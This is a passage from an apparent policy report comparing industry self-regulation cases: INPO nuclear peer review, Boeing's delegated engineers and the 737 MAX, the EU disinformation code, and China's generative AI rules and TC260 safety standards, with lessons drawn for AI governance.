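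Shared exposure alone did not always persuade a reluctant company to improve. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board, and its top executives left. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because companies knew that it could step in if their peers failed to persuade them. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that one of those disclosures ended in a shutdown order.

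The NRC did not delegate its regulatory role to INPO. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed their relationship in 1991. Its report, *Nuclear Regulation*, stated that INPO had no legal authority over the companies and that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

Safety indicators improved greatly. According to INPO's figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often follow equipment faults or operator mistakes, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer inspection, because the figures include no comparison group of plants outside INPO, and after Three Mile Island the NRC also tightened its rules while companies retrained operators and replaced equipment. Peer inspection also had gaps. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered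 that leaking acid had eaten almost completely through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's had prevented the damage.

Secrecy helped INPO's teams get frank answers, but it also kept outsiders from checking the system. The campaign group Public Citizen obtained 56 INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reported that the group accused the NRC of hiding the industry's findings from the public and failing to address problems INPO had raised.

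King and Lenox attribute part of INPO's success to the small number of companies and to regulation that limited competition between them. Limited competition may matter less than they thought. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets and utilities sold reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found no sign that safety at these plants got worse, and some measures improved. A reactor earns money only while it is running, so avoiding unplanned shutdowns is good for both safety and profit. An AI developer that delays a model to test it usually doesn't profit from the delay.

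### Boeing's delegated engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few specialists to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' own employees make findings on its behalf. These engineers apply the government's rules rather than draft them, but they influence what the rules mean in practice by deciding, for example, whether a test result is good enough and whether a concern needs to reach the regulator.

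The FAA changed the arrangement between 2005 and 2009. Previously it had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, called Organization Designation Authorization, it gave authority to Boeing, which chose and managed the engineers. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

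Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The most detailed evidence about the delegated engineers comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation with access to about 600,000 pages of records.

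The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, including safety documents on MCAS that it had at first kept.

Several of Boeing's representatives knew of problems that the FAA did not. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly, and in 2016 a representative asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Both happened in the crashes. The FAA never heard about the 2016 concern, which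 Boeing reviewed before concluding that there was "No real requirement violation" and making minor adjustments.

Another case concerned how Boeing described the MCAS software. Minutes of a 2013 meeting recorded a warning that presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing disputes this account and says the team decided to keep using the name MCAS.

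The representatives had reason to be careful about what they reported, because Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In Boeing's own survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. An international team of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure, and said that Boeing's internal procedures kept representatives from speaking freely with FAA staff.

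The FAA also came under pressure. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

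This evidence shows how information failed to reach the FAA, but it does not show that delegation makes aircraft less safe in general. The committee investigated only Boeing, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had a single passenger death while flying aircraft that manufacturers' employees had largely certified. The investigators also acknowledge that not every failure to inform the FAA broke its rules. A representative could follow the rules and still not tell the regulator about a lethal fault. This is a failure of internalization despite formal compliance, since someone who accepted the purpose of certification would probably have passed on a "catastrophic" test result.

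The pressure continued after the first crash. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines over interference with delegated staff between September 2018 and May 2019. Claims Journal (2020) reported that at least four managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory were involved, including the vice president in charge of 787 operations. The FAA (2025) later proposed another $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, an employee pushed a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee of a similar conflict in having to test General Electric's engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

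By then the FAA had taken back one part of the delegated work, the final inspection of each aircraft. It ended Boeing's authority to approve individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks doing the inspections. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two sides reached similar findings, and the FAA returned full responsibility to Boeing in July 2026.

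Because Boeing and the FAA inspected aircraft in alternating weeks, the FAA could directly compare a company's inspectors with the government's, which is rare in this field. But Boeing knew that the FAA was making the comparison and that its own authority depended on the result. Checking a finished aircraft against an approved design is also easier than judging a new design, the stage at which MCAS went wrong. A more useful test will be whether the findings still match after the FAA turns its attention elsewhere. The FAA says that it will continue to assess Boeing's safety culture.

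### The European disinformation code

In 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms to write a code against disinformation and said that it might propose legislation if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation that October, along with advertising associations. They promised, among other things, to label political advertisements, remove fake accounts and help researchers. A panel of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics, which the Commission had set up to advise on the draft, objected that the code had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement.

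Later assessments largely agreed with the panel. The Commission concluded in 2020 that the code had made platforms' policies more visible, but that companies applied it unevenly and did not supply enough data to show whether it worked. The European Court of Auditors found in *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable.

The Commission then issued guidance on how to improve the code, and 34 organisations signed a new version in June 2022. Fact-checkers and civil society groups joined the companies in drafting it. It had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and the largest platforms had to report every six months using common indicators. Signatories could still choose which commitments to accept.

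Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn and would soon rename X, left the code in May 2023. It was still bound by the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under that law for misleading users with its paid verification badges, keeping an inadequate register of advertisements and denying researchers access to data. The code also covers advertising and research access, so X still had legal duties related to the voluntary commitments it had abandoned.

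The code took effect as a code of conduct under the Act on 1 July 2025. This made it a form of co-regulation, in which the law sets duties, a public authority can enforce them and firms help write the detailed means of meeting them. Signing remains voluntary, but the Commission may take an unexplained refusal into account when it decides whether a platform has broken the law. A platform that follows the code can cite this as evidence that it is reducing risks, and independent auditors must check every year whether it has kept its commitments.

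As this date approached, companies promised less. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, found that large platforms accepted almost a third fewer commitments in early 2025 than in 2022. The cuts were deepest in fact-checking. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, according to Axios. The companies may have been willing to make some promises only while nobody could enforce them. But American politics had also turned sharply against content moderation in those months, so the new legal status may not have been the main cause.

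Independent researchers have found that the platforms only partly kept many of their remaining promises. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, examined the companies' first reports under the 2022 code and found frequent gaps, including missing figures and descriptions of policies instead of results. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024. It also found partial compliance and little evidence of what the measures achieved.

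These evaluations relied heavily on what the companies disclosed. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, measured content directly in 2025 by searching six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for posts on subjects such as health, climate and the war in Ukraine. Misleading posts made up about 20% of what users were likely to see on these subjects on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and YouTube, and 2% on LinkedIn. X, the only one of the six outside the code, ranked in the middle. Membership is therefore a poor guide to how much misleading content a user will see, but this does not prove that the code had no effect, because the platforms differ in their users and formats.

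### Conditions behind the better results

Nuclear power has the best record of the four. It alone had inspectors who came from outside the plant, knew the work well enough to notice problems and could stay long enough to find them. Boeing's representatives also knew the work well, but they answered to managers who had delivery dates to meet. Responsible Care and the first disinformation code relied mainly on what companies reported about themselves.

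The inspectors' findings also had consequences. The operator of a badly run reactor faced pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs and, in the end, a regulator that could close the reactor. Short and Toffel's results from many facilities support this part of the explanation, which would otherwise rest on a single industry. A strong legal power is not enough if the regulator lacks the information to use it. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not know about the simulator test.

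Shared exposure is harder to assess. Chemical companies also suffered for one another's accidents, which was their main reason for creating Responsible Care. King and Lenox point out that the companies shared a reputation, which they could protect by improving public relations as well as by reducing pollution. Nuclear companies shared both a reputation and the financial cost of an accident.

Each case resembles AI in some ways and differs in others that affect how much it can teach:

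| Case | Similar to AI | Different from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Competitors share a reputation and assess much of their own conduct | Public emissions data let researchers compare firms |
| Nuclear power | A few companies run a technology in which one accident could bring restrictions on all | Plants change slowly, and their owners share the cost of accidents |
| Aviation | Company engineers know more than the regulator and work to release dates | The law requires approval before sale, and investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed |
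| Online platforms | Some of the same companies deal with the same European regulator | The harm comes mainly from what users post, and people disagree about what counts as harm |

Aviation is the closest precedent for engineers who run safety tests inside an AI company. Like their counterparts in aviation, these engineers may find a fault that their employer would prefer to treat as minor, and a regulator with a small staff may depend on them to report it. The disinformation code is a closer precedent in legal form, since the EU later used a similar mix of voluntary commitments and binding law for general-purpose AI. The nuclear model would be the hardest to copy. AI developers guard their methods from competitors, so they would risk more than nuclear operators do by letting a rival's engineers watch their staff at work for two weeks. There is also no law that makes AI developers pay for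 one another's accidents.

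## China's 2023 generative AI rules and the consultation that softened them

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published a draft rule on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The draft would have made companies responsible for everything their models produced. Scholars and companies, including some of China's largest technology firms, objected, and the final version in July required much less of companies. Most of the evidence about the firms' influence comes from comparing texts.

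### How the regulator gathers outside views

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of online services and generative AI. Since its founding in 2014, its central task has been to control online content. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026) describes it as, in practice, a Communist Party institution that issues and enforces regulations under a government name. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) finds that it has less expertise in the technical and legal details of AI than in content control, so it relies heavily on outsiders. It may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation.

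The CAC has published drafts of nearly all its new regulations for comment since the State Council, China's cabinet, began requiring this in 2018. Anyone can comment by email or letter, and for most rules also through a Ministry of Justice website. The CAC does not publish the comments or discuss them with the people who sent them, and it usually holds only one round of consultation.

Officials also consult companies and experts they choose in private. According to Sheehan, these consultations range from informal conversations to workshops and commissioned reports, and officials ask some outsiders to write parts of a regulation.

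The CAC normally circulates a draft among its own bureaus and then among other ministries before publishing it for comment. After the comment period, it sends a revised version to the ministries again. A change made after publication may therefore have come from another ministry rather than from a company's comment.

### The April 2023 draft

The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), held a company offering a chatbot or image generator responsible as the producer of its output, even if other people generated the content through their own software connected to the company's model. It required the output to be "true and accurate" and reflect the "Socialist Core Values", and the company had to ensure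 that its training data was truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If the model produced something forbidden, the company had three months to prevent a repeat, for example by retraining it.

The CAC had carried this approach over from its rules for online content. It suited generative AI badly because a model generates new answers and sometimes gets facts wrong, however carefully its developer trained it. Brussee gives the example of a drawing of a dragon, which is false as a picture of a real animal but true as one of folklore. The developer can't know in advance which way someone will use it.

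*Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023), written before the final text appeared, reports the main objections to the draft. Industry representatives and lawyers doubted that anyone could guarantee the truth of training data drawn from the open internet. Seven Chinese scholars objected to a clause that required a security assessment of every public service, and wanted it limited to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

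Other scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the pushback "unprecedented" and reports that major technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. It singles out Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft.

Few outsiders expected the objections to achieve much. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, asked ten experts about the draft, and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. Earlier research on Chinese lawmaking had also suggested that officials settle most questions before they publish a draft.

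### What the final text changed

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies published the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the final version.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public in mainland China |
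| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve them |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
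| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the main change from the draft to the final rules as a shift from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. A company whose chatbot gave a wrong date would have broken the draft rule however hard it had tried to prevent mistakes, but it complies with the final rule if it has taken effective measures to improve accuracy.

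The exemption for research and internal use attracted the most attention. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models. They credited public comments for the change.

The change may have been less of a reversal than it looked. Sun and Zeng had argued in June that the usual English translation of the draft was misleading, because the Chinese text already applied only to companies that served the public. If they were right, the CAC was spelling out an existing limit. That would still have helped companies, since the draft never defined "the public" and a firm could not be sure whether a system licensed for its own staff counted.

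The final rules kept some of the draft's strict requirements, including the ban on politically forbidden content and companies' responsibility as content producers. During an inspection, companies must now explain their training data and algorithms and supply technical and data support, which Sun and Zeng read as stricter than the draft's demand for descriptions. Companies can also still face penalties under other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection, so dropping the fines matters less than it seems to. The clearest loss was to users, because the final rules removed the draft's specific protection against profiling.

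### Brussee's comparison of 25 rules

To find out whether this case was unusual, Brussee collected the CAC's regulatory documents from 2014 to 2023. For 25 of them, both a public draft and a final version were available. Brussee then measured how similar the two versions were, using two standard measures that gave broadly the same picture. One of them, Jaccard similarity, compares the sets of different words in two texts:

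Jaccard similarity = number of words found in both texts ÷ number of words found in either text

If a draft reads "providers must ensure data accuracy" and the final version reads "providers must improve data accuracy", the two versions share four of the six different words they use, so the similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. The measure does not show whether a rule became stricter or looser, because swapping the draft and the final version gives the same score.

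Brussee then sorted the rules by how strong the CAC's own preferences were likely to be. They were strong on censorship, critical infrastructure and the CAC's own procedures, and moderate on AI and data exports. They were weak on matters between businesses and their customers, such as the protection of personal data. The median similarity was 0.78 where preferences were strong and 0.53 where they were weak. In other words, the CAC rewrote rules much more when it cared less about the result. (One subheading in the article states this finding the wrong way round.)

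Rules also tended to change more when more agencies signed them. The correlation between the number of agencies and the similarity score was −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on the other, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Neither is strong evidence, because with 25 documents a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The relationship became much stronger when Brussee removed one exception, a cybersecurity rule that 13 agencies signed and that hardly changed. Brussee suggests that the rule was too closely tied to national security to leave much room for revision. This is plausible, but removing a case that doesn't fit from such a small set can easily exaggerate a pattern.

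Brussee found no clear support for two other explanations. The eight rules on new technologies or new methods of regulation changed about as much as the rest. Rules on socially contentious subjects also did not change more overall, though Brussee had to estimate which subjects were contentious because the CAC does not publish the comments. Within that group, rules on personal data changed a lot, while rules on online content changed little. Brussee points out that people who object to content controls are objecting to the state itself.

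The generative AI rule was the second most heavily revised of the 25 rules and had the second-highest number of signatory agencies. It therefore fits the pattern that rules signed by more agencies were revised more heavily, but its novelty does not explain the revision.

### Why the comments found an audience

Brussee concludes that the CAC acts on comments when they advance its own agenda. The CAC normally puts security first, and companies that ask for more freedom have little to offer it. Generative AI was different because falling behind the United States could count as a security risk. Brussee says companies could therefore have argued that lighter rules served a goal the leadership already had, but does not document any that did.

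The state had strong reasons of its own to soften the rules. The Carnegie Endowment reports that economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, while American limits on chip exports threatened the supply of hardware for training models. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese developers were behind. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final rule second, after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures is one sign of an agency's influence.

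In their published questions and answers on the final rule, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the first reason officials give for making it is to carry out the instructions of President Xi Jinping and the Party. They quote Xi telling the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, to value the development of general AI while guarding against its risks. They do not mention the public comments. The Politburo met on 28 April 2023, in the middle of the comment period, so the CAC received the leadership's instruction and the public's objections within the same month.

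Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, note that the final text came out a day after Premier Li Qiang met internet companies and gave them an encouraging message. The meeting shows that the softer rule was part of a wider change in the government's attitude to the industry, but it cannot explain why the CAC approved the rule, which it did earlier, on 23 May.

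This reasoning risks being circular, since almost any successful comment can be said afterwards to have served one of the state's goals. A more demanding test is whether the CAC also rejects comments that would have helped it. Its 2022 rule on data exports suggests that it sometimes does, when officials have not yet recognised the problem. The rule made companies undergo a security assessment before sending certain data abroad. The work paralysed the CAC's local offices, and the regulator granted only a handful of licences in the first year or two. In 2024 it reversed many of the restrictions. Brussee thinks the CAC might have done well to take businesses' concerns more seriously from the start.

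### Influence before a draft exists

Comparing drafts with final versions also does not show any influence companies have before the draft. Sheehan traces one likely example to Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. After a face-swapped video went viral in 2019, Chinese officials began to plan rules for "deepfakes", realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. Tencent also owns games, a film studio and streaming services, and could use the same technology in all of them.

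In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative. The institute described uses of the technology in entertainment, education and health care and urged governments not to rush into regulation. "Deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. A Party document from December 2020 still referred to deepfakes, but the draft rule the CAC published in January 2022 used "deep synthesis".

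Brussee attributes this to business lobbying. Sheehan is more cautious and says it "remains a mystery" how the term entered the drafting process. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up once others were using it. Companies had opportunities to make their case. In 2019 the CAC had asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Leading platform companies attended the committee's workshops, and the committee invited companies to submit recommendations along with descriptions of their software.

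If Tencent did influence the rule, it may not have got what it wanted. Its report covered much more than face-swapping to show how useful the technology was, and the CAC adopted a similarly broad definition that included AI-written text and edited images. Sheehan suggests that the report may have contributed to a milder rule with a much wider reach, though officials may have planned a broad rule anyway. Comparing the January 2022 draft with the final rule would not reveal any of this, because the term had already changed by the time of the draft.

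### The 2026 rule on AI companions

A more recent rule, on AI companions, followed a similar course. In December 2025 the CAC published a draft covering chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer users emotional contact. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, a newsletter issue by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, includes a translated critique by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm. An existing standard let companies train models on users' conversations by default if users could turn this off within four clicks. The draft instead required separate consent, which Chen expected many users to refuse, depriving companies of valuable training data. Chen and Ding predicted that the final text would be softer, citing the 2023 rule as a precedent.

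The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rule in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (Concordia AI, 2026) compares it with the draft. The draft covered human-like AI in general, while the final rule covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and explicitly excludes tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user seemed suicidal. The final rule instead requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

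Protection of minors became stricter at the same time. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. They must also provide separate modes for different age groups, whereas the draft had required a single mode for all minors.

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, concludes that the CAC removed requirements that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale. Its list of changes does not mention the consent requirement that Chen criticised, so the list is no evidence that this objection succeeded. The revision is also hard to describe as a simple victory for industry, because it tightened the rules for minors. After hearing the objections, officials added a ban on virtual partners for minors, which makes companies lose customers.

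Parts of both revisions look like fixes to a badly written rule, as when Vietnamese firms pointed out that the draft chemical rule required the wrong fire extinguishers. The change to the human takeover requirement is harder to classify, because companies with millions of users may not have been able to staff it, but a person in crisis may have lost a real safeguard.

### What the revisions can tell us about compliance

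Neither revision shows how much the comments themselves mattered. In the 2023 rule, the change that most closely matches an objection is to the security assessment, which the CAC narrowed much as the seven scholars had proposed. But a ministry or a company in a private meeting may have asked for the same thing.

The timing raises further doubt, because the CAC approved the text only 13 days after comments closed. Officials could have read the main objections as they arrived, but they may also have begun revising before the deadline. The six other agencies still had to agree, and their influence is hard to separate from the public's. For example, when the CAC finalised its 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, it added a clause against monopolistic practices. Sheehan thinks the clause most likely came from the market regulator, which had joined as a signatory. A word count would include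 this clause among the changes made after consultation.

Brussee acknowledges that the factors in the study influence one another, that 25 documents are too few to separate cause from effect, and that closed-door talks may continue during the comment period. Those talks may matter more than written comments, and they leave no public record to compare.

Softer rules can also raise compliance by themselves. Suppose a developer filters its training data and checks a sample of its model's answers, but the model still makes mistakes. The developer would be breaking the rule in the April draft but may well comply with the July text, even though its engineers have changed nothing and its managers' opinion of the regulator has not improved.

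Companies followed the rule's formal procedure quickly. According to Sun and Zeng, eleven had filed details of their algorithms and received approval to serve the public by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rule took effect. They had a commercial reason to act fast, since approval opened the market to them. Researchers cannot compare companies that commented with similar ones that did not, because the CAC does not publish who commented. No one has surveyed these companies' opinion of the CAC before and after the consultation either, as the Vietnamese trial did with its firms.

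Under another Chinese rule, companies adjusted their systems to meet a requirement that came from their critics. In 2020 a magazine exposé described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, pushed couriers to run red lights to meet deadlines. After a public outcry, the CAC put protections for such workers into its rule on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted these protections. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the delivery companies said improving the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan said in a public filing that its system now calculated four delivery times and gave the courier the longest. Sheehan did not measure whether couriers were better off, and anecdotal reports suggest their work remained gruelling and insecure.

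## Company drafters in China's AI safety standards

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment of services that could sway public opinion, but they do not explain how to test a chatbot. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance, explained how in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), released that February. The document lists 35 drafting units, 17 of them companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Any of the 17 that offered a public chatbot then had to assess it against a document it had helped write.

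### How TC260 makes a standard

A Chinese national standard starts as a proposal. Once the Standardization Administration approves it, TC260 invites organisations to apply as drafters. The drafters write a text, which TC260 publishes for comment and revises. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration then issue the final version.

TC260 can also publish a "technical document" on its own authority, which is quicker. *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, explains that this route does not require an open call for drafters. The 2024 requirements were a technical document, so the list of 17 companies may reflect TC260's choices as much as the companies' own interest.

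According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, TC260 published a draft for public review in October 2023. It finished the document less than five months later, then began turning it into a national standard. A draft of that standard appeared in May 2024, with a comment deadline that Geopolitechs gives as 22 July. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

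The May 2024 draft of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* left the space for drafting organisations blank. A small developer that wanted to comment could not tell from the draft which of its competitors had worked on it.

The final standard has 41 drafting units, of which 23 are companies. Eleven of these companies were also on the earlier list. DeepSeek, Kuaishou and Lenovo were among the 12 newcomers, while Zhipu (now Z.ai), SenseTime and Baichuan were among the six that left. Neither list includes Tencent or ByteDance. The other drafting units are universities, laboratories and state bodies, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Six of these come before Baidu, the first company, on both lists. Chinese standards conventionally list drafters in order of contribution, which would suggest that companies did not dominate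 the drafting despite their number. Neither document shows who wrote which clause.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but a company cannot lawfully launch a chatbot that could sway public opinion until it has filed the service with the CAC. The filing must include a safety assessment, and TC260 instructs companies to follow the methods in the earlier document and submit the report. GB/T 45654-2025, which followed that document, also supports filing, so a developer that ignores it risks being unable to launch.

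The company first builds its testing tools. These include a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update every week, and three banks of test questions, which it should update every month. It then samples its training data and its model's answers, either by itself or through an outside assessor. The sizes and pass marks are the same in the 2024 document and the 2025 standard:

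| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| The model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
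| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model can therefore pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. The company also writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones. The two refusal tests are harder to game, because a model that refuses everything passes one and fails the other. The questions the model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by blocking all political questions.

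Under the 2024 document, the company marks each clause as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. Officials also refer to the document when they judge the service.

Breaking a clause does not automatically disqualify an application. The company can argue that a different measure makes the service equally safe, or explain how it will meet the requirement later. This flexibility favours companies that already know which explanations officials accept.

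The arrangement is therefore a form of co-regulation, in which the CAC can keep a service off the market.

### What a drafting seat is worth

Companies seldom publish their reasons for joining a drafting group, so most of the evidence about their motives is indirect. One likely reason is that members learn the requirements early. A developer needs 3,000 questions for the three question banks, and a company in the drafting group can start preparing them before other companies have seen a draft.

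Companies may also take part in drafting for the status it brings. BestHub's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security* presents Ant Group, the owner of the payment service Alipay, as "one of the primary contributing units". The article reads like company publicity, so it is reasonable evidence that the credit is worth advertising, though poor evidence of what Ant contributed.

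Some drafters are also potential suppliers. Topsec, Sangfor and Qihoo sell cybersecurity products, and stricter testing could bring them customers. The chip designer Enflame may have benefited from another clause. TC260 added a supply chain assessment to the 2024 text after the October draft, according to a note by the text's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The clause required companies to check whether their supply of chips and software was stable, and American export controls gave them reason to prefer chips from a Chinese designer. There is no evidence that Enflame asked for the clause, and the main text of the 2025 standard does not contain it, although Enflame was still a drafting unit.

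Influence over the tests themselves would be most valuable to companies, and developers would presumably most like to lower the pass marks. The pass marks stayed the same while 12 companies joined the drafting and six left. If companies did influence the pass marks, they probably did so before February 2024.

In the 2024 document, the pass marks for training data and refusals were requirements. The 2025 standard moves them to an appendix "for reference", but keeps the 90% mark for answers in its main text. Officials reviewing a filing may still expect companies to meet the marks in the appendix.

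Other revisions loosened some requirements and tightened others. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own threshold. It also drops a requirement to give the workers who label training data enough time for each task. But developers must now check their models for backdoors and send security updates to models that run on phones. The test questions must now also cover every language and type of content the service supports.

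This mixture does not look like simple regulatory capture. It also does not show who won each argument, because TC260 does not link changes to the companies that wanted them.

### Who leads the work

Many of the drafters are companies, but none of the leaders of TC260's new AI safety working group, WG9, comes from one. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, reports that TC260 set up the group in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency response centre, a think tank under the industry ministry, the police research institute that helped draft the generative AI standard, and a government centre that evaluates information security.

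Before March, a special working group handled AI safety alongside other new technologies such as quantum computing. WG9 held its first meeting on 31 March. More than 200 organisations took part in a meeting in May, so attendance alone gives a company little influence. State-linked leaders can decide which projects go ahead, while companies compete to supply the technical detail.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced a separate committee for AI standards in December 2024. Its members include people from universities and from companies such as Baidu. A large developer may therefore deal with two sets of standard-setters, one close to the internet regulator and one close to the ministry that promotes the industry.

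### The target of 1,000 companies

Official plans also give companies a role after a standard is finished. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with the CAC and two other agencies, set a target for 2026: "More than 1,000 companies shall engage in standards indoctrination, implementation, and promotion."

CSET translates *xuanguan* as "indoctrination", which sounds harsher than the original, an everyday bureaucratic term for publicising a rule and getting people to carry it out. Officials want companies to spread the standards to other companies and put them into practice, which makes this the plainest official statement of participation as a compliance tool.

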